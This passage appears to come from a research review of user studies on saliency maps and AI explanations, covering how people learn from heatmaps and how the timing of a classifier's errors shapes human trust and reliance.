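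The unrelated maps were a control to check whether simply having a map makes people pay more attention. They did not raise scores on wolves and huskies, which is evidence against this. Colin and colleagues also suggest that a wrong explanation is worse than none, but the evidence for that is weak. The group that saw unrelated maps scored only 2 to 5 points below the no-map group on wolves and huskies, and slightly above it on leaves.

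Screening also partly explains how quickly participants learned in this study. The researchers collected data from 1,150 people and analysed 723. They excluded anyone who made a mistake in the practice session, which tested whether people could use a map to work out a classifier's rule, or who failed the quiz or an attention check. The benefit of five Grad-CAM maps therefore applies to people who had already shown some skill at reading such maps.

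### What maps make people notice

Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested maps on a network without a deliberately planted bias. They asked 64 people with a technical background to predict whether the network would recognise a cat or a horse in each of 14 images. For each image, participants could study 12 similar examples with the network's answers, which included six correct detections, three misses and three false alarms. Half of the participants also saw saliency maps for the examples, but not for the image they were asked about. Participants who saw maps predicted 60.7% of the outcomes correctly, compared with 55.1% for those who did not (p = .045), a difference of less than one image in 14.

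Neither group did well. The network reported the animal in 10 of the 14 images, so anyone who always answered "yes" would have scored 71%. Participants mostly overestimated the network, expecting it to be right 67.3% of the time when it was right on 42.9% of the images.

With maps, participants predicted 43.8% of the misses correctly, against 36.7% across all participants. The correct prediction for a miss was "no", which suggests that maps didn't raise the score merely by making people say "yes" more often. The study can't show how quickly participants learned, because each image came with its own set of examples and the analysis used one total per person.

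Maps had a much larger effect on what people noticed. Alqaraawi and colleagues also asked participants which features the network responded to. In the group with maps, 83.9% of the features named were things a map can mark, such as ears, legs or outlines. In the group without maps, the figure was 54.6%, and participants more often mentioned the background or colours of the image. General properties, such as the brightness of a whole photograph, can also affect a network's output, but a map cannot mark them, so participants who see maps may learn to ignore them.

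Im and colleagues found signs of the same problem among people with machine learning experience. In one of their tasks, participants studied 32 examples and then judged whether blurring part of an image would change a bus and train detector's answer. It would have helped them to notice that blurring did not change the answer when the detector had found no vehicle in the original image. Of the participants without maps, 83.3% described this pattern, compared with 12.5% of those with Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad maps. One participant with Grad-CAM maps thought instead that the detector struggled with vehicles seen from certain angles.

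In their other task, participants had to say which of two detectors was more likely to be right about an image. The researchers had trained one detector to find buses and trains, and had trained the other on mislabelled images so that it looked for cars, vans and trucks. Some participants received artificial "oracle" maps, which the researchers drew by simple rules so that the difference between the two detectors' maps always revealed the better detector. A participant who worked out what the difference meant could have answered all 12 questions correctly.

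Hardly any participants seem to have learned to read the maps. Those who had oracle maps in both training and test averaged 75.6% accuracy, not significantly better than the 67.8% of those without maps. This is discouraging because the participants had relevant experience, the code was simple and the maps were never wrong, yet 32 examples were not enough for them to learn the skill.

Participants who saw real SmoothGrad maps only in training got 80.0% of their predictions right, while those who also had them at test got 48.9%. Participants' descriptions of their approach suggest a possible reason. When maps were available only in training, 38.9% said they had matched test images to similar examples. When maps were also available at test, only 5.6% said so, and more people tried to work out the answer from each map separately. But the experiment had only 43 participants in seven groups, about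 six per group. Neither SmoothGrad group differed significantly from the no-map group after correction for multiple comparisons, so this explanation remains a guess.

### Who learned and who did not

Baer and colleagues gave each of their 200 participants 20 training trials with feedback and 20 test trials without it. Because the time series and the AI were artificial, the researchers could control exactly how correct the heatmaps were. Each participant saw only one level of correctness. In one group, the heatmap covered the whole decisive stretch of the curve. In the other three, the researchers shifted it sideways so that it covered only 85%, 70% or 55% of that stretch.

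Average accuracy in the test was 69.0% with fully correct heatmaps, 62.5% at the 85% level, 54.4% at 70% and 52.5% at 55%. The drop from fully correct heatmaps was statistically clear at the two lowest levels but not at 85%, where the loss could be anything from zero to about 15 points. Participants at the two lowest levels seem to have learned next to nothing. The standard deviations of their scores were 13.1 and 12.5 points, not much more than the 11.2 points expected if everyone had tossed a coin 20 times.

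During training, only the group with fully correct heatmaps rose clearly above chance. Its average did so by the seventh trial, but participants may have learned the rule sooner. Baer and colleagues plotted running accuracy, which averages all the trials so far, so early guesses still lower the average after people have found the rule. With several hundred participants, the average would also have been less uncertain and might have been clearly above chance sooner.

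More importantly, hardly anyone scored near the average. With fully correct heatmaps, test scores fell into two clusters, one near chance and one far above it. Of the 51 people in this group, 23 got at least 16 of the 20 trials right. If everyone had been guessing, probably none would have. Worse heatmaps reduced the number of people who learned, rather than making everyone slightly less accurate. At the two lowest levels of heatmap correctness, nobody scored above 75%.

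A rising group accuracy curve can misrepresent how individuals learn. Suppose ten people start out guessing. Five of them discover the rule, one after each of trials 2, 5, 8, 11 and 14, and make no mistakes from then on. The other five never discover it. The group's expected accuracy climbs from 50% to 75% in small steps, as if everyone were slowly improving, but each person is either guessing or always right. To tell whether learning is gradual or sudden, researchers need to look at each person's sequence of answers.

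After the test, Baer and colleagues asked participants what pattern the AI used. It used local peaks and valleys. Of the 23 participants who saw fully correct heatmaps and predicted the AI accurately, 12 named this pattern, 9 named something else, such as the overall trend, and 2 named no pattern. The other 11 may have learned to link shapes under the colour to classes without being able to say how, since abstract curves are hard to describe. Or they may have found a way to use the heatmap that worked even though they didn't understand the AI's rule.

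The opposite mismatch also occurred at the 85% level, where 17 people named the right pattern but only 8 of them predicted at least 80% of the answers. A slightly misplaced heatmap may let people grasp the general idea but mislead them about individual curves. Some answers may also have earned credit for a passing mention of "peaks".

Across all groups, 23 people described only the heatmap. They said, for instance, that the AI focused on the hot areas, which is true of any heatmap and doesn't help to predict a class. Six of them had fully correct heatmaps, so better maps would not have helped, but an instruction to look at the curve under the colour might have.

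Participants judged their own learning poorly. At the 70% and 55% levels, where scores were close to chance, 40% and 37% of people still agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% in the fully correct group. In the fully correct group, people who felt they understood the AI tended to predict it somewhat better. At the other levels, perceived understanding and prediction scores were mostly unrelated.

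### Reading the map or learning the AI?

Where people learned in these experiments, they made most of their progress in the first few examples. This looks more like discovering a simple rule, such as "snow means wolf", than gradually improving at seeing patterns. But the experiments were short, and several used AIs whose behaviour can be described in one sentence, so they don't show whether people could learn to read the maps of a more complicated classifier over hundreds of examples. Alqaraawi and colleagues recommend studies that last days or weeks for this reason.

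It is also hard to tell what people learned. In the time-series experiment, the heatmap showed them where to look, and they learned from feedback which class a peak stands for. Someone who read the heatmap perfectly but hadn't worked out the classes would score about 50%, and someone who knew the rule but ignored the heatmap would do little better, because the curves were full of random peaks and valleys. A high score therefore requires both abilities, but a low score could come from lacking either one. All four groups had heatmaps and feedback, so comparing them doesn't show which ability people lacked.

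Colin and colleagues tested participants without maps, and this test is more informative when participants do well. If those who trained with maps outperform those who trained without them, they must know more about the classifier. If they don't, as with the foxes, they may have misread the maps, or read them correctly and found nothing useful.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues came closest to separating the effects of feedback and maps by varying them independently. Feedback without maps raised accuracy by 30 points, while maps shown at test without feedback brought no significant improvement. But participants without feedback had little chance to discover what a highlighted region implied. A newcomer would not know from a map highlighting the sky that the model will answer "daytime". Maps may become useful only once people know a few of the AI's answers, and the study had too few participants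 per group to rule out such a combined effect.

Some correct predictions may involve no learning. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models, in place of human participants, predict the output of text classifiers. On several datasets, the language models were right more than 70% of the time when given only a task description and the category names, with no examples to learn from. The classifiers were wrong on half of the texts, so the language models must have reproduced many of their errors by doing the task themselves.

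People could do the same with images. If a participant and a classifier find the same foxes confusing, the participant can score above 50% on a balanced set without knowing anything about the classifier. A group that trains without maps is therefore a better baseline than 50%, because its members find the same images confusing. Baer and colleagues had no such group, although their participants had little prior knowledge to apply to the artificial curves.

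## Experiments that remove the maps to see what was learned

Saliency maps can raise people's scores because people learn something from them, or because the maps help only while they are on the screen. To find out which has happened, researchers can remove the maps after training, as Colin and colleagues did. If the people who trained with maps still score higher than those who trained without them, they learned something from the maps. If the lead disappears, the maps probably helped only while they were visible.

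Colin and colleagues tested people without the maps to find out what they had learned about a classifier. Other researchers have used such tests to measure whether people have learned the task itself, for example whether they can identify butterflies on their own after practising with maps.

Participants who lose their advantage when the maps are removed may still have learned something. A test without maps can't detect skill at reading maps, because people need a map to use that skill. In the time-series experiment by Baer and colleagues, for example, even participants who had learned the AI's rule needed the heatmap to apply it.

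### Teaching people to tell species apart

*Teaching Categories to Human Learners with Visual Explanations* (Mac Aodha, Su and colleagues, 2018) taught online crowdworkers to classify images. Each learner was taught either butterflies (five species), retinal scans (healthy or with one of two conditions), or handwritten Chinese characters (three characters). Learners classified 20 teaching images and saw the correct answer after each one. Some also saw a heatmap, which alternated with the image every half second and marked the regions that a neural network used as evidence for the correct category. Everyone then classified 20 new images without feedback or heatmaps.

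About 40 people learned each kind of image by each of four methods. The table gives their average test accuracy in percent. Guessing would give about 20% for the butterflies and 33% for the scans and characters.

| Teaching method | Butterflies | Retinal scans | Chinese characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random images | 65.2 | 51.1 | 47.1 |
| Random images with heatmaps | 67.3 | 62.6 | 58.9 |
| Selected images | 65.0 | 64.6 | 51.9 |
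| Selected images with heatmaps | 68.3 | 72.4 | 46.4 |

Only the first two rows isolate the effect of the heatmaps, because the two methods with selected images chose them by different criteria. With random images, heatmaps raised test accuracy by about 12 points on the scans and characters, but by only 2 points on the butterflies. Mac Aodha and colleagues give no significance tests for these averages. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 20 points, chance would often produce a gap of 4 or 5 points between two groups of 40. The 12-point gains are probably real, but the 2-point gain could be due to chance.

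For the scans, choosing better teaching images helped about as much as adding heatmaps. But for the characters, people who saw selected images with heatmaps did worse than people who saw random images with heatmaps. Everyone in the first group worked through the same sequence, and its fourth image was so unusual that the vast majority got it wrong. Mac Aodha and colleagues suspect that this early example misled the learners. When they based the selection on people's judgements of which characters look alike, and rated the clarity of the heatmaps by hand, accuracy rose to 65.4%. A fixed training sequence can produce an order effect as large as the benefit of the maps.

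The experiment does not show why the heatmaps helped. Learners had to look at the feedback for at least two seconds but could take longer, and those with heatmaps may have studied the images for longer because the alternating display gave them more to look at. A group shown meaningless heatmaps would have helped to test this.

Wang and Vasconcelos (2020), in *SCOUT*, taught people to tell apart two similar birds, the hooded warbler and the Kentucky warbler. In a first test of 20 images, all the learners answered "Don't know" to every image. One group then studied ten pairs of birds in which only the regions that distinguish the two species were bright and the rest was dark. In a final test of 20 images without highlights, this group averaged 95%, compared with 60% for learners who had seen randomly placed highlights and 77% for those who had seen fully lit images.

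The fair comparison is with the fully lit images, which puts the benefit of informative highlights at 18 points. The 35-point gap with random highlights overstates the benefit, because random highlights hid useful parts of the birds and the researchers had told learners not to be distracted by the dark regions. The random-highlight group's low score does show that misplaced highlights can interfere with learning, and that the informative highlights did not work merely by making the display more interesting.

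Wang and Vasconcelos do not say how many people took part or how much their scores varied, so it is hard to judge how reliable the 18 points are. They published the experiment again in 2023 with the same figures, so the later paper is not a replication. Their highlights also differ from ordinary saliency maps because they mark evidence for one species that is not evidence for the other, which is what a learner needs to know. An ordinary map marks the evidence for a single category and, as they point out, often covers the whole bird in a close-up.

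In an earlier experiment, *Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (Goyal, Wu and colleagues, 2019) compared both kinds of map by teaching 26 graduate students in machine learning to tell pairs of bird species apart. Each session covered one pair, with nine training images and five test images, and students completed 6.2 sessions on average. After a wrong answer in training, students were told only that it was wrong, or were also shown either a Grad-CAM map or highlights on the regions that distinguish the two species. The test images had no maps or highlights. Test accuracy was 71.1% after training with neither, 74.3% after training with Grad-CAM maps, and 78.8% after training with the distinguishing regions highlighted.

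The evidence that the third method beats simple feedback is weaker than Wang and Vasconcelos suggest when they call it much more effective. Goyal and colleagues could be only 87% confident that it was better, short of the usual 95%. Grad-CAM's 3-point lead is even less certain. If the sessions were evenly divided, each method had about 270 test answers, and chance alone would often produce a difference of 4 points. The students also saw few maps, because maps appeared only after mistakes. A student who got seven of the nine training images right saw only two.

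Müller concludes that category learning is the one image-focused task in which saliency maps consistently helped. This conclusion is based on the study by Mac Aodha and colleagues and the 2023 version of the warbler experiment. Both support the idea that maps can teach, but only the study by Mac Aodha and colleagues tested ordinary heatmaps, and it found a clear benefit for two of its three kinds of image. The maps in both studies pointed to evidence for the correct category, whereas people who learn from a classifier that makes mistakes will sometimes see maps that point to evidence for the wrong one.

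Later work has also taught categories without heatmaps. *L-WISE* (2024) used a neural network to choose images of suitable difficulty and enhance the features that distinguished each category. Learners who trained this way were more accurate at test and finished the same number of training trials in 20–23% less time. The images included photographs and pictures of tissue and skin. Enhanced images show learners where to look, as heatmaps do, but also make the features there easier to see.

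### Learning where to look

Maps might also train people's attention, so that they later look in the right places on their own. Roads, Mozer and Busey (2016), in *Using Highlighting to Train Attentional Expertise*, tested this with fingerprints. Their highlights came from human experts, not an AI. A red spot blinked at the first place an expert had looked, and when the participant looked there too, the spot moved to the expert's next location.

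Participants first inspected 16 pairs of prints for ten seconds each. They then followed the red spots over eight of those pairs, eight times per pair, and finally inspected all 16 pairs again without spots. An eye tracker recorded their gaze, and a statistical model scored how closely it resembled experts' gaze rather than novices'.

Roads and colleagues ran three versions of the experiment with 12 new people in each:

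- When the spots followed an expert's gaze, participants' own gaze became more expert-like (p < .001). The change was about as large for pairs they had not trained on, so they had not just memorised a path.
- When the spots followed a novice's gaze, participants' gaze did not become more expert-like. Familiarity with fingerprints therefore can't explain the first result.
- When the spots followed an expert's gaze from a different pair of prints, participants' gaze again became more expert-like (p = .006). The change was not significantly smaller than in the first version.

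The third result suggests that participants may mainly have learned to look at the central part of a print, where experts look for the overall pattern of ridges. Spots taken from another pair still marked that area but no longer matched the fine details of the print on the screen. With only 12 people per version, the researchers could easily have missed an additional benefit from those details.

The same control would be useful in studies of saliency maps, where some learners could train with maps that belong to other images of the same category. If they did as well as learners trained with the correct maps, they would probably have learned a general habit, such as looking at a bird's head, rather than anything specific to each image.

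Roads and colleagues did not ask participants whether the prints matched, so their study can't show that looking in better places made anyone better at comparing fingerprints. They distinguish knowing where to look from knowing how to use what one finds. Participants in Baer and colleagues' study needed both, and many failed even though the heatmap showed them exactly where to look.

### Learning from explanations of tables

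The most detailed recent comparison of performance with and without explanations used tabular data rather than images. In *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) asked 335 people to predict an AI's answers about cases with five attributes, such as the alcohol content and acidity of a wine. Each person worked on one of three datasets, on income, wine quality or forest type.

One group never saw explanations. A second saw importance bars, which showed how much each attribute had contributed to the AI's answer. A third saw signed bars, which also showed which of the two possible answers each attribute favoured.

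Everyone completed two sessions. Each session began with ten training cases, in which participants predicted the AI's answer, predicted it again with the bars if their group had them, and then saw the AI's actual answer. They then completed two blocks of 18 test cases without feedback, one block with bars and one without, in random order. The group without explanations did both blocks without bars. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions.

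| Training and test | Income | Wine | Forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bars in training or test | 68.4 | 61.3 | 58.0 |
| Trained with importance bars, tested without | 73.7 | 69.1 | 58.6 |
| Trained with importance bars, tested with | 80.1 | 65.4 | 61.7 |
| Trained with signed bars, tested without | 79.7 | 66.7 | 56.6 |
| Trained with signed bars, tested with | 85.8 | 83.8 | 94.7 |

After the bars were removed, people who had trained with them kept a lead of 5 to 11 points on income and wine, but had no lead on forest types. The paper calls the lasting advantage significant but notes that the pattern varies by dataset. Its appendix shows a significant advantage in only one of the six comparisons, for importance bars on wine.

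The small comparison group may be part of the reason. Bin Rawshan and colleagues mainly wanted to study how people reason with the bars, so for every person without explanations, they assigned four to importance bars and two to signed bars. That left roughly 16 people without explanations per dataset. Even the 11-point lead on income was not significant, so the study could easily have missed real learning.

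On the forest data, people shown signed bars predicted 94.7% of the AI's answers, probably because they could add up the bars on each side and pick the larger total. When the bars were removed, they did no better than people who had never seen any. A researcher who tested them only with the bars might have concluded that they understood the AI very well.

The study can't show whether practice made people better at reading the bars, because nobody trained without bars and then took the test with them. Bin Rawshan and colleagues also built a computer model of how participants reason and used it to simulate longer training. In the simulation, accuracy without bars rose with the number of training cases and then levelled off, while accuracy with signed bars was at its maximum from the start. If people behave the same way, only a test without explanations would show their learning curve.

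The results for importance bars are the more relevant ones for image maps, because Grad-CAM also discards evidence against a category. Bin Rawshan and colleagues suggest that this may make such maps harder to interpret. But importance bars have an advantage over heatmaps, because each bar is labeled with an attribute. Someone looking at a heatmap has to work out which feature of the highlighted region matters before they can learn a rule about it. The gains of 5 and 8 points on income and wine therefore don't show how much people would learn from image maps.

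### Other kinds of AI help

Studies of other kinds of AI help have reached different conclusions about whether people learn from it. *Confident Teacher, Confident Student?* (2024) gave people three tasks in a row, with AI help only in the second. Accuracy rose in the second task, but in the third it was no better than in the first. The four groups that received explanations did no better than the two control groups, so adding explanations to the AI's predictions seems to have improved neither accuracy during the AI-assisted task nor learning.

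*Tool and Trainer?* (2025) found lasting gains in cancer diagnosis. After 15 cases with full AI help, participants diagnosed later cases on their own with an average accuracy of 87.7%, compared with 77.8% for people who had never had help. A third group, for whom the AI had only highlighted the nodule and estimated the probability of cancer, reached 82.4%. Those highlights showed where the nodule was, not what influenced the AI. They also always came with the probability, so the result can't show how much highlights teach by themselves.

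Feedback may explain some of the disagreement in this literature. Learners in the butterfly and bird experiments found out whether their answers were right, whereas people who work alongside an AI often don't. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human--AI synergy* (2025), a meta-analysis, identified ten studies that gave people feedback on their performance during the main task. Only two of them had people label or classify images with explanations, so there is little evidence on how much people learn from saliency maps when they also learn the right answers during ordinary work with an AI.

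It is also unclear what people retain from incorrect explanations. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), which did not use saliency maps, poor AI suggestions lowered people's average score from 0.29 to 0.14. But people could see the suggestions when they answered, so they may have been following bad advice without learning anything false. The warbler experiment gives more direct evidence of lasting harm, because learners who saw random highlights still did worse after the highlights were removed.

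The experiments with maps and highlights described above also tested people soon after training, and none reports a test weeks later. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) shows why a later test matters, although it studied a text chatbot. The chatbot corrected people's mistakes about which information was true during each conversation, but over four weeks their accuracy steadily declined on new items they judged alone after the conversations. If people come to rely on saliency maps in a similar way, a single test on the first day would not detect it.

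### Why a good teacher spoils a later comparison

When people learn something from maps, it also affects their results in any later condition without maps. In the income data from Bin Rawshan and colleagues, people trained with signed bars scored 85.8% with the bars and 79.7% without them, a benefit of 6 points within the same people. The benefit was 17 points when they were compared with people who had never seen the bars. The smaller figure leaves out what people had learned from the bars and could still use without them.

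With the forest data, the same two comparisons give benefits of 38 and 37 points, because people had learned nothing measurable that could carry over. A within-participant comparison is therefore most likely to underestimate the benefit of the explanations that people learn the most from. It could even rank an explanation that teaches people to do the task alone below one that they only rely on.

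Bin Rawshan and colleagues took precautions against this. In their main study, each person saw only one type of explanation. In an earlier interview study, 20 students each completed two sessions, and the researchers scheduled any session without explanations first. That order works for interviews about how people reason, but it would bring back the practice confound in a study that compares scores.

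## Experiments that vary when the AI makes its mistakes, and what happens to trust

People who work through 40 images with an AI also learn how often it is right. They start with an expectation, perhaps from the study's instructions or from experience with other AI systems, and revise it as they see correct and incorrect answers. Researchers can study this learning by showing every participant the same answers from the AI and varying only when the mistakes come. If participants who saw the mistakes early end up with a different opinion of the AI from those who saw them late, the difference is an order effect.

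Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025), in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, distinguish primacy effects, in which people give too much weight to early information, from recency effects, in which they give too much weight to late information.

### How the timing of mistakes can change an opinion

In a simple model of this learning, a participant's estimate of the AI's accuracy moves a little towards each new result:

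new estimate = old estimate + w × (result − old estimate)

The result is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, and w is the weight of the newest case. If w is 1/n for the nth case, the estimate is the plain average of the results so far, so their order doesn't affect the final estimate. A constant w gives recent cases the most weight (a recency effect), while a w that shrinks faster than 1/n gives early cases the most weight (a primacy effect).

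Suppose an AI is right on 40% of the first 20 images and 80% of the next 20, for an average of 60%. A participant who starts with an estimate of 50% and gives each new result a weight of 0.1 will end with an estimate of about 75%. If the two halves change places, the same participant will end at about 44%, despite seeing the same answers.

Even unbiased participants will have different opinions partway through if they see the cases in different orders. After 20 images, the plain average of what they have seen is 40% in one order and 80% in the other. A difference in their estimates points to primacy or recency only once everyone has seen the same cases.

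### Stated trust, agreement and justified reliance

Stated trust is the trust participants report in a questionnaire, for example by rating the statement "The model is very reliable." Agreement is how closely their answers match the AI's. Neither shows whether their reliance on the AI is justified, which depends on whether they accept its correct answers and reject its wrong ones. Accepting wrong answers is over-reliance, and rejecting correct ones is under-reliance.

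A participant can judge the AI's overall accuracy perfectly and still rely on it badly. Suppose the AI is right on 24 of 40 images, and a participant knows it is right 60% of the time but can't tell which answers are right. If they accept 60% of its answers at random, they will accept about 14 of the 24 correct answers and about 10 of the 16 wrong ones.

### Early mistakes matter to people who notice them

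In *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, Nourani, King and Ragan (2020) tested how the order of an AI's correct and wrong answers affects trust. They showed 111 people 40 photographs of insects and other arthropods, each with a species label and a saliency map. The AI was simulated, with 19 correct labels and 21 wrong ones. Some participants saw all the correct labels first, and others saw all the wrong ones first. About half had taken at least a year of university courses in entomology, while the rest knew little about insects. Everyone rated their trust in the system from 1 to 7 after every five photographs.

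Order made no significant difference to the novices, who overestimated the AI's accuracy either way. Each trial showed only the photograph, the label and the map, so they probably missed many of the errors and couldn't learn from them how reliable the AI was.

The participants with training in entomology reported more trust, averaged over the eight ratings, when the correct labels came first (p < .001). This difference alone is not evidence of bias, because someone who simply tracked the share of correct labels would have averaged 80% in this order and 17% in the other.

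Their estimates at the end are better evidence, because everyone had by then seen the same 40 labels. Trained participants who had seen the correct labels first still gave higher estimates of the AI's accuracy (p < .001), which is a primacy effect. Trained participants also lost trust readily when the AI got worse but gained only a little when it got better. Of the 28 who saw the correct labels first, 21 wrote that their trust had declined. Of the 27 who saw the wrong ones first, only eight wrote that it had grown, and 11 expressed strong distrust. One of them noticed the improvement but called the earlier mistakes "too scandalous". On the final trust questionnaire, the effect of order narrowly missed significance (p = .055).

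The maps could not have helped anyone spot the errors. An entomologist drew them to mark where she would look to identify each animal, so they highlighted sensible regions even when the label was wrong. Nourani and colleagues also advised participants to consult the maps when they didn't recognise an animal, which may have reassured the novices. Every participant saw maps, so the study can't show whether this happened.

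### Do early successes cause over-reliance?

A later experiment with cooking videos suggests that a good first impression of an AI can also do harm. In *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance*, Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2021) asked 110 students to check whether kitchen staff followed nine rules, such as cutting carrots only on rectangular boards. The students used an AI tool that searched 30 videos for actions and objects. Four rules involved things the AI detected well, four involved things it detected badly, and the ninth was an attention check. Some students started with the AI's strengths and others with its weaknesses. About half also saw explanations, which listed relevant video segments, detected activities and confidence scores rather than showing heatmaps.

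Students who started with the AI's strengths misjudged more of the rules than those who started with its weaknesses (p < .05). But the students who started with its weaknesses underestimated how well the AI detected the things it was good at (p < .05) and were less confident in those estimates. The two groups' estimates for the AI's weak points did not differ significantly. The researchers conclude that early successes made students rely on the AI too much, while early failures gave them too low an opinion of it.

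The evidence that students underestimated the AI's accuracy is more direct than the evidence that they over-relied on it. The researchers compared students' estimates of the AI's accuracy with its real accuracy. They inferred over-reliance mainly from wrong verdicts on the rules and from how much students said they had used the explanations, and did not report how often students accepted a wrong search result.

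Tiredness could also have produced the extra errors. Students who started with the AI's strengths reached the hard rules at the end of a roughly 20-minute task, when they may have been less careful. If they had stopped checking the AI, one might also expect fewer searches per rule, but the researchers found no effect of order on the number of searches.

Explanations did not remove the order effect on errors or improve students' understanding of the AI. When students predicted whether the AI would match a video frame to a search, they were right 59.9% of the time with explanations and 60.1% without. Guessing would give 50%. But students with explanations were more confident in their predictions.

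### No order effect on trust in a face detector

Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, got a different result with a task in which almost anyone can spot the errors. They showed 153 people three rounds of 30 photographs in which a simulated AI had drawn boxes around human faces. Everyone saw the AI get 18 of the 90 photographs wrong, but depending on the participant, its accuracy rose from 70% to 90% over the three rounds, stayed at 80%, or fell from 90% to 70%.

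All participants judged whether the AI was right about each photograph. One group also corrected the boxes and believed that the AI would learn from the corrections between rounds. This group rated the AI as less accurate and trusted it less than the group that only judged the answers (both p < .01). The researchers suggest that people remembered the errors better because they had spent time fixing them.

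Whether the AI's accuracy rose or fell had no significant effect on final trust, even though participants noticed the change. Those who had seen the AI improve were much more likely to report an improvement than those who had seen it decline. Their final trust seems to have depended on the whole session, as it would if they had averaged all the results.

The results may conflict with those of the insect study partly because the changes in accuracy differed in size. In the insect study, the AI went from always right to always wrong or the reverse, while the face detector's accuracy changed by only 20 percentage points. A primacy effect could exist in both settings but be too small to detect with the face detector. The face detector was also fairly accurate throughout, so no participant started with a long run of failures.

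### Two larger experiments with blurred faces

Pesenti and colleagues wanted to know whether order effects threaten explanatory interactive learning, a method in which people correct an AI's explanations and an algorithm uses the corrections to improve the AI. The algorithm chooses which items users see, so they may encounter many mistakes in a row. If this made people trust the AI too little or too much, their corrections could become less useful.

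In the first experiment, 359 people each saw 40 heavily blurred photographs, each containing one face. A blue box marked where a fictitious classifier had supposedly found the face. The researchers treated the box as an explanation because it showed which part of the image had led the classifier to detect a face. Participants had six seconds to confirm the box or move it. Of the 40 boxes, 24 were exactly right, and the other 16 either missed the face entirely or covered a quarter of the correct area.

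Each participant saw one of three versions of the experiment, all of which used the same images. The classifier's accuracy rose from 40% in the first half to 80% in the second, stayed at 60%, or fell from 80% to 40%. Half of the images were hard, meaning that people in a pilot study had placed the box less accurately on them.

The researchers measured accuracy as the share of the correct box that the participant's final box covered, and agreement as the share of the classifier's box that it covered. The table gives the main results.

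| | Rising accuracy | Constant accuracy | Falling accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants' accuracy | .76 | .75 | .76 |
| Agreement with misplaced boxes, easy images | .14 | .15 | .13 |
| Agreement with misplaced boxes, hard images | .19 | .24 | .24 |
| Trust and perceived accuracy, from 1 to 7 | 3.06 | 3.11 | 3.13 |

The quality of participants' corrections hardly depended on when the classifier made its mistakes. Corrections of misplaced boxes were slightly more accurate when the classifier got worse (.70) than when its accuracy was constant (.67). The researchers suggest that participants who saw the classifier get worse had more practice by the time they saw most of the misplaced boxes, but also that the difference may be noise. Questionnaire scores did not differ significantly either (p = .909).

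The clearest order effect was in agreement on hard images, where participants who saw most of the mistakes early (the rising group) were less influenced by misplaced boxes than the other two groups. The difference was only .05, but agreement could not reasonably fall to zero. Half of the misplaced boxes overlapped the correct position by a quarter, so someone who always found the face would have had an average agreement of about .13. Above that baseline, agreement was about .06 in the rising group and .11 in the others. Seeing mistakes early may therefore have reduced the boxes' already small influence by almost half.

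Pesenti and colleagues interpret this as a small primacy effect, in which early mistakes make people more cautious. They found no sign that early successes lead to over-reliance, since agreement was the same in the falling and constant groups.

Trial position could also explain the lower agreement. In the rising group, six of the eight misplaced boxes on hard images came in the first half of the session, compared with two of eight in the falling group. If participants became less careful with time, the rising group would agree less with misplaced boxes, whatever they thought of the classifier. But the constant group should then have fallen between the other two, and it did not, so trial position is probably not the whole explanation.

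But each group saw the images in one fixed order. A few hard images at a bad point in that order could have affected everyone in the group, and adding more participants would not average this out. Using several random orders for each pattern of accuracy would have shown whether the result depended on a particular order.

### Did participants start afresh after an update?

The second experiment tested whether experience in one session affects behaviour in the next. Another 354 people corrected 40 boxes from a classifier that was right on 40%, 60% or 80% of them. They then waited five seconds while the classifier was supposedly updated, and corrected another 40 boxes. In this second session, everyone saw the same images in the same order, and the classifier was right on 60% of them.

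This design is a cleaner test of carryover because the groups differed only in what they had seen before. In the second session, participants' average accuracy was .78 in all three groups. The researchers found no significant effect of order on agreement, which averaged .63 after a poor first session, .62 after a middling one and .61 after a good one. Final questionnaire scores were 3.38, 3.43 and 3.34 (p = .821).

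Accuracy with misplaced boxes again differed slightly, at .68 for people who had seen the classifier improve and .70 for those who had seen it decline. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that the apparent improvement may have made the first group rely on the classifier slightly more, but they caution that the difference may be noise.

Agreement is a poor measure of trust by itself, because anyone who places boxes correctly will agree more often with a more accurate classifier, whether or not they trust it. In the first session, agreement was .42 with the least accurate classifier, .57 with the middle one and .70 with the most accurate. The researchers used this comparison only to check that the classifiers' accuracy had affected agreement as intended.

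They suggest that people reset their expectations when they learn that a model has changed. This is plausible, but the study had no group that continued to the second session without being told of an update. Participants may have started afresh because of the announcement, or they may have judged each box independently throughout.

Pesenti and colleagues conclude that order effects are not a serious problem for explanatory interactive learning. The evidence is good for tasks like theirs, because the two experiments were large and measured behavior as well as self-reports. The quality of participants' corrections, which matters most for improving an AI, barely changed with order.

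The results are weaker evidence about saliency maps. Participants can check a box by looking for the face, so they have little need to trust the classifier. But if a heatmap highlights the background behind a wolf, the viewer can't tell from the image whether the map is wrong or the classifier used the background. The only clear effect on agreement came from hard images, where participants had more trouble checking the box themselves. Order effects could therefore be larger with heatmaps, although these experiments don't test that. They also used a fictitious classifier, and sessions of 40 six-second trials are too short to show how trust develops over days of use.

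### Opinions can change while accuracy stays the same

A participant's opinion of an AI can also change while its accuracy stays constant. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) expanded the earlier face experiment and added two experiments with text. The AI was right on 80% of the items in every round, and participants estimated its accuracy after each round.

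In the expanded face experiment, with 107 people, estimates fell between the first and third rounds. The experiment also separately varied whether participants corrected the boxes and whether they believed the AI was learning from them. Neither had a significant effect on trust, although the paper's abstract reports that feedback lowered it. The 2020 finding of lower trust is therefore less certain than it first appeared, especially since the new analysis reused some of the original data. People who corrected boxes did report a more negative change in the AI over time (p < .05).

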